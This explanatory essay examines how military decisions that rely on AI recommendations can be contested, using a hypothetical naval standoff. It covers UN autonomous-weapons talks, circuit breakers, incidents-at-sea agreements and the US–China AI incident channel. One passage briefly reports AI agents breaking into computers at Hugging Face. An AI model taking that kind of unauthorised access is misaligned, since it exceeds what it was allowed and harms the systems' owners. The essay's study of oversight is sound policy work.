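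The conference settled on a two-year mandate for the expert group. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN vote the month before.

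Even a binding protocol might not affect the standoff. The talks concern autonomous weapons, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), and A's readiness model is not one. The convention is also meant to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects, whereas A's frigate hit the warship its captain had aimed at. The American argument that autonomy can make attacks more precise may well be right, but a precise attack during a crisis can still start a war.

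## How a decision can be contested before, during and after a crisis

None of A's ten rises in readiness was clearly unlawful, but someone could still have challenged one of them. Contestation is a challenge to a decision that someone other than the person who made it must answer, and that can change or reverse the decision. It would have occurred if the officer who noticed on the sixth day that A's patrols were causing A's alarms had told a superior who had to respond and could order the patrols home. A complaint that nobody had to read would not have counted as contestation.

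### What a working challenge needs

A parliamentary committee that receives regular reports on A's model exercises oversight, but it may do so for years without anyone asking it to reverse a decision. A commander can veto the model's recommendation without giving reasons and without anyone having challenged it. An explanation gives A's reasons for a decision but does not change it.

Contestation works only if it meets five conditions:

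- **Standing:** the rules allow this person or body to bring a challenge.
- **Access to the grounds:** the challenger can find out what the decision rests on.
- **Time:** someone can consider the challenge before the harm becomes irreversible.
- **A duty to answer:** a body other than the author of the decision has to respond.
- **Power:** that body can change the result.

A disputed credit card charge in the United States meets all five. A customer who never received the goods has 60 days to write to the bank that issued the card. The bank must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and settle the dispute within 90, and it cannot collect the disputed amount in the meantime.

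### The civilian model

The best-known right to contest an automated decision is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The article restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows such decisions, the person can usually contest the result, give their point of view and demand that a human intervene.

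In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended this protection to some advice. It held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides. By the same reasoning, if A's commander routinely approves the model's recommendation every morning, the recommendation would itself count as the decision in the standoff.

American scholars have worked out what a right to contest automated decisions requires in practice. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes how programmers wrote hundreds of incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, which wrongly refused people medical care and food aid. Citron proposes audit trails that record the rules behind each decision, and wants officials who hear appeals to explain in detail why they relied on the computer. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot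 Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that the United States should create a general right to contest AI decisions, and look for models in existing procedures such as credit card disputes.

In war, armies keep their reasons for targeting people secret, because telling them would warn them. The decision also happens too quickly for them to contest it. A and B have no common judge, so no body has both a duty to answer B's sailors and the power to overrule A's navy. Nobody can undo a sinking the way a bank can refund a wrong charge.

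The civilian model therefore cannot protect B's sailors directly. It can still help A design its own procedures, because A has people who are allowed to see the grounds for a decision and superiors who can overrule a commander.

### Before a crisis

Before a crisis, legislatures have the time and power to change the rules. A's parliament could require the defence minister to personally approve the readiness level at which captains may fire on approaching ships. It would have to do so in advance, because later checks may come too late. Under the American War Powers Resolution of 1973, for example, a president who sends forces into hostilities without authorisation has 60 days to withdraw them, and the standoff lasted only ten days.

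A red team, a group assigned to challenge its own side's plans, has better access to the grounds for a decision. A War on the Rocks article proposes using AI as a live red team that tests every targeting recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. The AI could work faster than any committee, but commanders would soon learn to dismiss its objections unless someone had to answer them. The article also warns of a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. If the best option is a telephone call to B but A's model offers only three readiness levels, a red team that tests only those three will miss it.

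Suppliers can contest some uses through their contracts. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or make "high-stakes automated decisions". A company can refuse to renew a contract, but it may not be able to see how officers use its model on a classified network. A recommendation that a commander approves would probably not count as an automated decision unless the contract followed the Court of Justice's reasoning.

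Rival governments can also agree in advance to limit automation. Trump and Xi did so loosely when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

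This goes beyond the Biden–Xi statement of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is much less definite. No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) In the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) takes from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said that the countries should prevent security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account mentions no specific limits on military systems. The article also raises the question of whether a human would have to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole.

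A limit that vague provides little basis for contesting a decision. A human was involved in every decision in the standoff, so both A and B would have complied with the understanding up to and including the sinking.

### While the crisis lasts

During a crisis, the person best placed to object is often an analyst who sees that the evidence is weak. The analyst may have standing and access but no power. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed and put its dissent in the same document, but no official had to answer it before the invasion. Inspectors later found that the dissenters had been right.

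In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) treat Petrov's decision to report an alert as a false alarm as an act of disobedience in a system that favoured procedure. They ask whether military AI systems that control dangerous weapons would leave room for such an act. If the risks are too great to allow disobedience, they write, one must question whether anyone should build the system at all. A safer arrangement would make disobedience unnecessary. For example, A could give any duty analyst the right to demand a reply from an officer outside the chain of command before the next rise in readiness.

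A second assessment helps if it comes from different evidence. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned within minutes that none had detected a launch. Data from a training exercise had got into the live system, so a second program that processed the same data would also have shown an attack.

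The adversary can also contest a decision, and on some questions it has the best evidence. For example, only B knows for certain why it recalled its sailors. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty* off Egypt. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were heading for the area to investigate, so that it would not mistake them for an intervention. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president.

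However, neither side is obliged to answer a hotline. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined.

### After the shooting

After a crisis, inquiries and courts cannot undo deaths, but they may change the official account and the rules for future crises. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon's top general called it a "righteous strike". Journalists then used security camera footage to show that the driver of the targeted car worked for an aid organisation and had been loading water containers, and a week later the Pentagon admitted its mistake. The journalists had no formal standing and nobody had to answer them, but they could check the grounds for the strike using evidence that didn't come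 from the Pentagon.

War on the Rocks cites the military's review of that strike as an example of how armed forces learn, because investigators could reconstruct what the analysts saw and assumed. It argues that armed forces could not learn this way if nobody could trace how an AI system nominated targets.

Courts differ over whether they may hear such challenges. In 1998, American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the government had linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners denied this and sued, but in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case, ruling that the decision to attack was a political question that judges could not review. By contrast, in 2022 a district court in The Hague held the Netherlands liable for bombing a walled compound in Afghanistan in 2007, because the state had not given enough evidence that the compound was a military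 target. This approach avoids much of the secrecy problem, because the state had to justify its attack or lose, so the families did not need to see the intelligence.

In the standoff, B's families could try the same in A's courts if A's law allowed it. Many governments prefer to make voluntary payments, which can reach families sooner but let the government decide whether to respond to a claim at all.

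### Circuit breakers for the battlefield

Most challenges during a crisis fail for lack of time, and a circuit breaker would create some automatically. American exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, and a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index now halts share trading for 15 minutes. In their essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton propose a military version, which would work as follows:

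1. States agree on an "escalation metric", a number that combines measurable signs such as how many more fighters are involved, how far the fighting has spread and how many kinds of weapon are in use.
2. A treaty requires states to build a breaker based on this number into all their military AI systems, including those that only advise.
3. If the number rises too quickly, the breakers pause or scale back offensive operations on every side.
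4. Surveillance continues, so that commanders can see what is happening while they decide what to do.

The breaker would give an analyst, a minister or the other government the time they need to challenge a decision, but it would not determine whether the decision was right.

Whether the breaker trips depends on what it measures. In the standoff, B's steps grow by 8% a round, from 100 to 108 to about 117. A breaker that trips when a step is 25% larger than the last would never trip, however close the fleets came to battle. One that trips when B's total deployments exceed 480 would do so at the fifth step, when the total rises from about 451 to 587. But if A's sensors overestimate B's moves by 10%, A will count 496 after the fourth step and demand a pause that B does not think is due. Each may then suspect the other of cheating.

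Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a battlefield, unlike a stock market, has no exchange that could impose the pause. They cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as proof that states can cooperate on such things. But that organisation inspects factories and stockpiles, which is very different from getting two opposing fleets to stop within hours.

But A may not need an exchange. If A alone stops responding, its response factor is zero, and in the simple model the spiral ends at once. The treaty would matter mainly because it would make A less afraid of what B might do during the pause.

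An aggressor could exploit the breaker. Suppose B wants to seize an islet in the disputed waters. It sends coastguard vessels and fishing boats, which the metric does not count, and lands its men. When A sends frigates to remove them, the metric jumps and the breaker trips, so the pause protects B's gain. If B uses crewed ships and few AI systems, its own breaker hardly restrains it.

Brown and colleagues suggest that the metric could count subtler forms of aggression and that defenders could keep the right to respond proportionately. They also accept that defenders may suffer some short-term defeats, because the breaker would keep a skirmish from growing into a wider war. Extra boats are fairly easy to count, but the exception for defenders is more troublesome because both states in the standoff believe they are the defender, and each could use the exception to keep going.

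When people know what threshold will trigger a pause, they can also rush to act before it is reached. China introduced a stock market circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. It closed the market early on two days that week, apparently in part because investors hurried to sell before trading halted, and regulators suspended it. Navies that expected a pause would have a similar reason to send their ships out before it began. Brown and colleagues suggest that the Pentagon's AI office test such mechanisms in simulations, which would be a good way to look for this effect.

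### An agreement on autonomous incidents

A more modest proposal would regulate encounters without trying to halt them. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. In the 1960s, their ships and aircraft had followed each other so closely that several ships collided. Under the agreement, the two navies promised that:

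- ships shadowing another ship would stay far enough away to avoid a collision;
- crews would not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships;
- each side would give three to five days' notice of actions at sea that could endanger ships or aircraft;
- they would exchange information about incidents through their naval attachés and meet every year to review how the rules were working.

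The agreement's annual meeting came closest to letting either side contest a decision. A Soviet admiral could put a complaint about an American captain to American officers, who were there to respond and could change their own navy's orders. Neither side had to accept a foreign judge. A side could leave the agreement only by giving six months' notice.

The agreement did not settle disputes about where ships could go. In February 1988, two Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in waters that Moscow claimed off Crimea. Horowitz judges that the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly.

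Under Horowitz's version, governments would share information about systems that use machine learning, especially those they have deployed, and would notify each other in ways that keep an accident from escalating. This is harder than notifying a rival about ships, because nobody can observe from outside how much autonomy a vessel has, whereas a captain can see a gun turning towards him. It is also difficult to show that software did something by accident. Fujimoto and Benz add that governments normally clear up misunderstandings by exchanging evidence until they agree on an explanation. If A cannot explain why its drone fired, or promise that it will not happen again, B has little reason to believe an apology.

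Horowitz also notes that disclosure may reveal what a system can do, or help a rival make its own systems more reliable. He expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. It could still help in a crisis if officers on both sides had already spent years handling small complaints together and knew whom to call.

A and B could begin most of this without disclosing any software. They could agree to announce exercises, keep their ships apart and answer the radio, whether a person or a program was steering.

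### The American–Chinese incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would have "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares this wording with the Chinese text, which is almost the same but uses "AI" instead of "SI". Neither passage gives a starting date, defines an incident or specifies what each side must share.

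In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need to assign technical staff. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as agents built with OpenAI's models had done at the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

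The readiness spiral in the standoff would probably not qualify, because neither model malfunctions or breaks into anything. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divided incidents into those involving accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and those involving deliberate attacks using AI, and the spiral fits neither category. A channel for such crises would need a broader trigger, such as either side's belief that the other had misread a military move.

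Progress since September has been slow. On 11 November, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that setting up a direct channel was still an aim of the coming talks in Shenzhen. After those talks, Trump announced that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. By late November, there was no public report of anyone using the channel.

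Dialogue may still be worth having. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, but that dialogue could still help both understand the risks. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) refers to the need for "a habit of talking". A hotline is more likely to work in a crisis if officials test it every week than if they have only announced it.

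### The standoff with one mechanism at a time

Suppose A and B had introduced just one of these mechanisms before the standoff and left everything else unchanged.

| Mechanism | When it acts | What could have changed | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of exercises | Before the first alarm | A knows why B's sailors are returning and keeps its patrols at home | A believes the notice |
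| Call to B | First morning | A asks about the recall before sending patrols | B answers |
| Independent assessment | Second morning | A learns that B's new activity is a reply to A's patrols | The assessors use different evidence |
| Breaker on total deployments | Fifth step | Both sides pause while their readiness is still moderate | They agree on the count |
| Right to a reply for analysts | Sixth day | The officer reports that A is causing its own alarms | A superior can recall the patrols |
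| Minister's approval for the highest level | Last rise in readiness | The captain never receives permission to fire at five kilometres | The minister asks questions |
| Rules for close encounters | Tenth night | B's ship keeps its distance or answers the radio | B changes its standing orders |
| Joint inquiry | After the sinking | The 40 sailors are dead, but a second clash becomes less likely | Both governments consent |

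Notice of exercises takes effect earliest and takes almost no effort, but it would help here only because the spiral began with an exercise. If A's first alarm had come from a misidentified fishing fleet, B would have had nothing to announce. The rules for close encounters take effect last and would leave both fleets at their highest readiness, but they would prevent this sinking whatever had started the spiral. If A and B could adopt only two mechanisms, these two would be a sensible choice because they fail in different circumstances.

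A could unilaterally introduce the independent assessment, the right to a reply and the minister's approval. None of these measures would require A to trust B, so A has little excuse for waiting for a treaty.

### Speed and abuse

The main objection to contesting decisions is that a state that pauses to do so may lose to one that does not. In the war with Iran, American forces reportedly struck a thousand targets in 24 hours, which War on the Rocks calculates as about 86 seconds per decision. It also warns that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves.

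That figure assumes one team making every decision in turn. If 50 teams shared the work, each would have 72 minutes per target. A military could therefore make time to contest decisions partly by adding many more trained people, rather than only by slowing down. But more staff would not help when a missile is five minutes away and A has no time even for its normal checks. In that case, the only useful challenge is one made earlier, to the rules the ship will follow.

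An adversary can also abuse the chance to object. In October 1973, Egypt disguised its preparations to attack Israel as an exercise. In February 2022, Russia said its forces around Ukraine were on exercises and, nine days before it invaded, announced that some were going home. If B would claim to be holding an exercise whether or not it meant to attack, A learns nothing from the claim.

A can ask B for something that B would be less likely to grant if it were preparing to attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that after an alarm during a crisis the chance that B is preparing to attack is 67%, and A proposes that neutral observers visit B's harbour. If B would agree in 80% of cases when it was only exercising, but in 10% when it was preparing to attack, its agreement would lower the chance to about 20% and its refusal would raise it to about 90%. A refusal could mislead A badly, however,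 because B may only be hiding a new submarine. A should therefore agree on such visits with B in peacetime, when B can name the docks that observers may not enter.

A can also limit abuse by deciding which operations continue during a challenge, much as a bank suspends a disputed payment without closing the customer's account. A could withhold permission to fire first while keeping its missile defences on and moving its ships away from B's. A false objection would then gain B some time but would not leave A's crews defenceless.

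### Verifying restraint

Even if B promised to limit its AI, A would find the promise hard to check. Fujimoto and Benz compare this with the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked from outside like the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement can yet show whether an advanced AI model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. B could also show inspectors one version of its software and install another after they left.

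The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 may be a closer comparison than nuclear treaties. Fujimoto and Benz explain that it still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, partly because biological research has so many peaceful uses and so many companies and governments do it. They think military AI will probably be harder still to verify. They propose research into ways to monitor how much computing power armed forces use to develop AI, and to inspect parts of a system, such as its logs, without exposing the rest. Monitoring computing power might reveal a large new training project, but it would not show how many patrol ships an existing model is likely to recommend.

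Trust is an alternative to inspection, but it is hard to establish. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A state can "tie its hands" by making a public promise that would be damaging to break. They warn that the gain from breaking the promise may grow to outweigh the damage, new leaders may not share their predecessors' intentions, and voters may not punish a government for deceiving a foreign rival. The stakes in a dispute over fishing waters are much smaller, so an ordinary promise may be more credible there, but A would still worry about B's next government.

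Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", actions that make it difficult or impossible for a state to do what it has promised not to do. In the standoff, the most practical version would restrict ships instead of software. B has no way to check a promise that A's model will never recommend firing first, but it can check by satellite whether A is keeping a promise to hold its frigates 150 kilometres from B's usual patrol area. A could break that promise, but at 30 kilometres an hour its frigates would need five hours to reach that area, and B could use the time to telephone and ask why they were coming.
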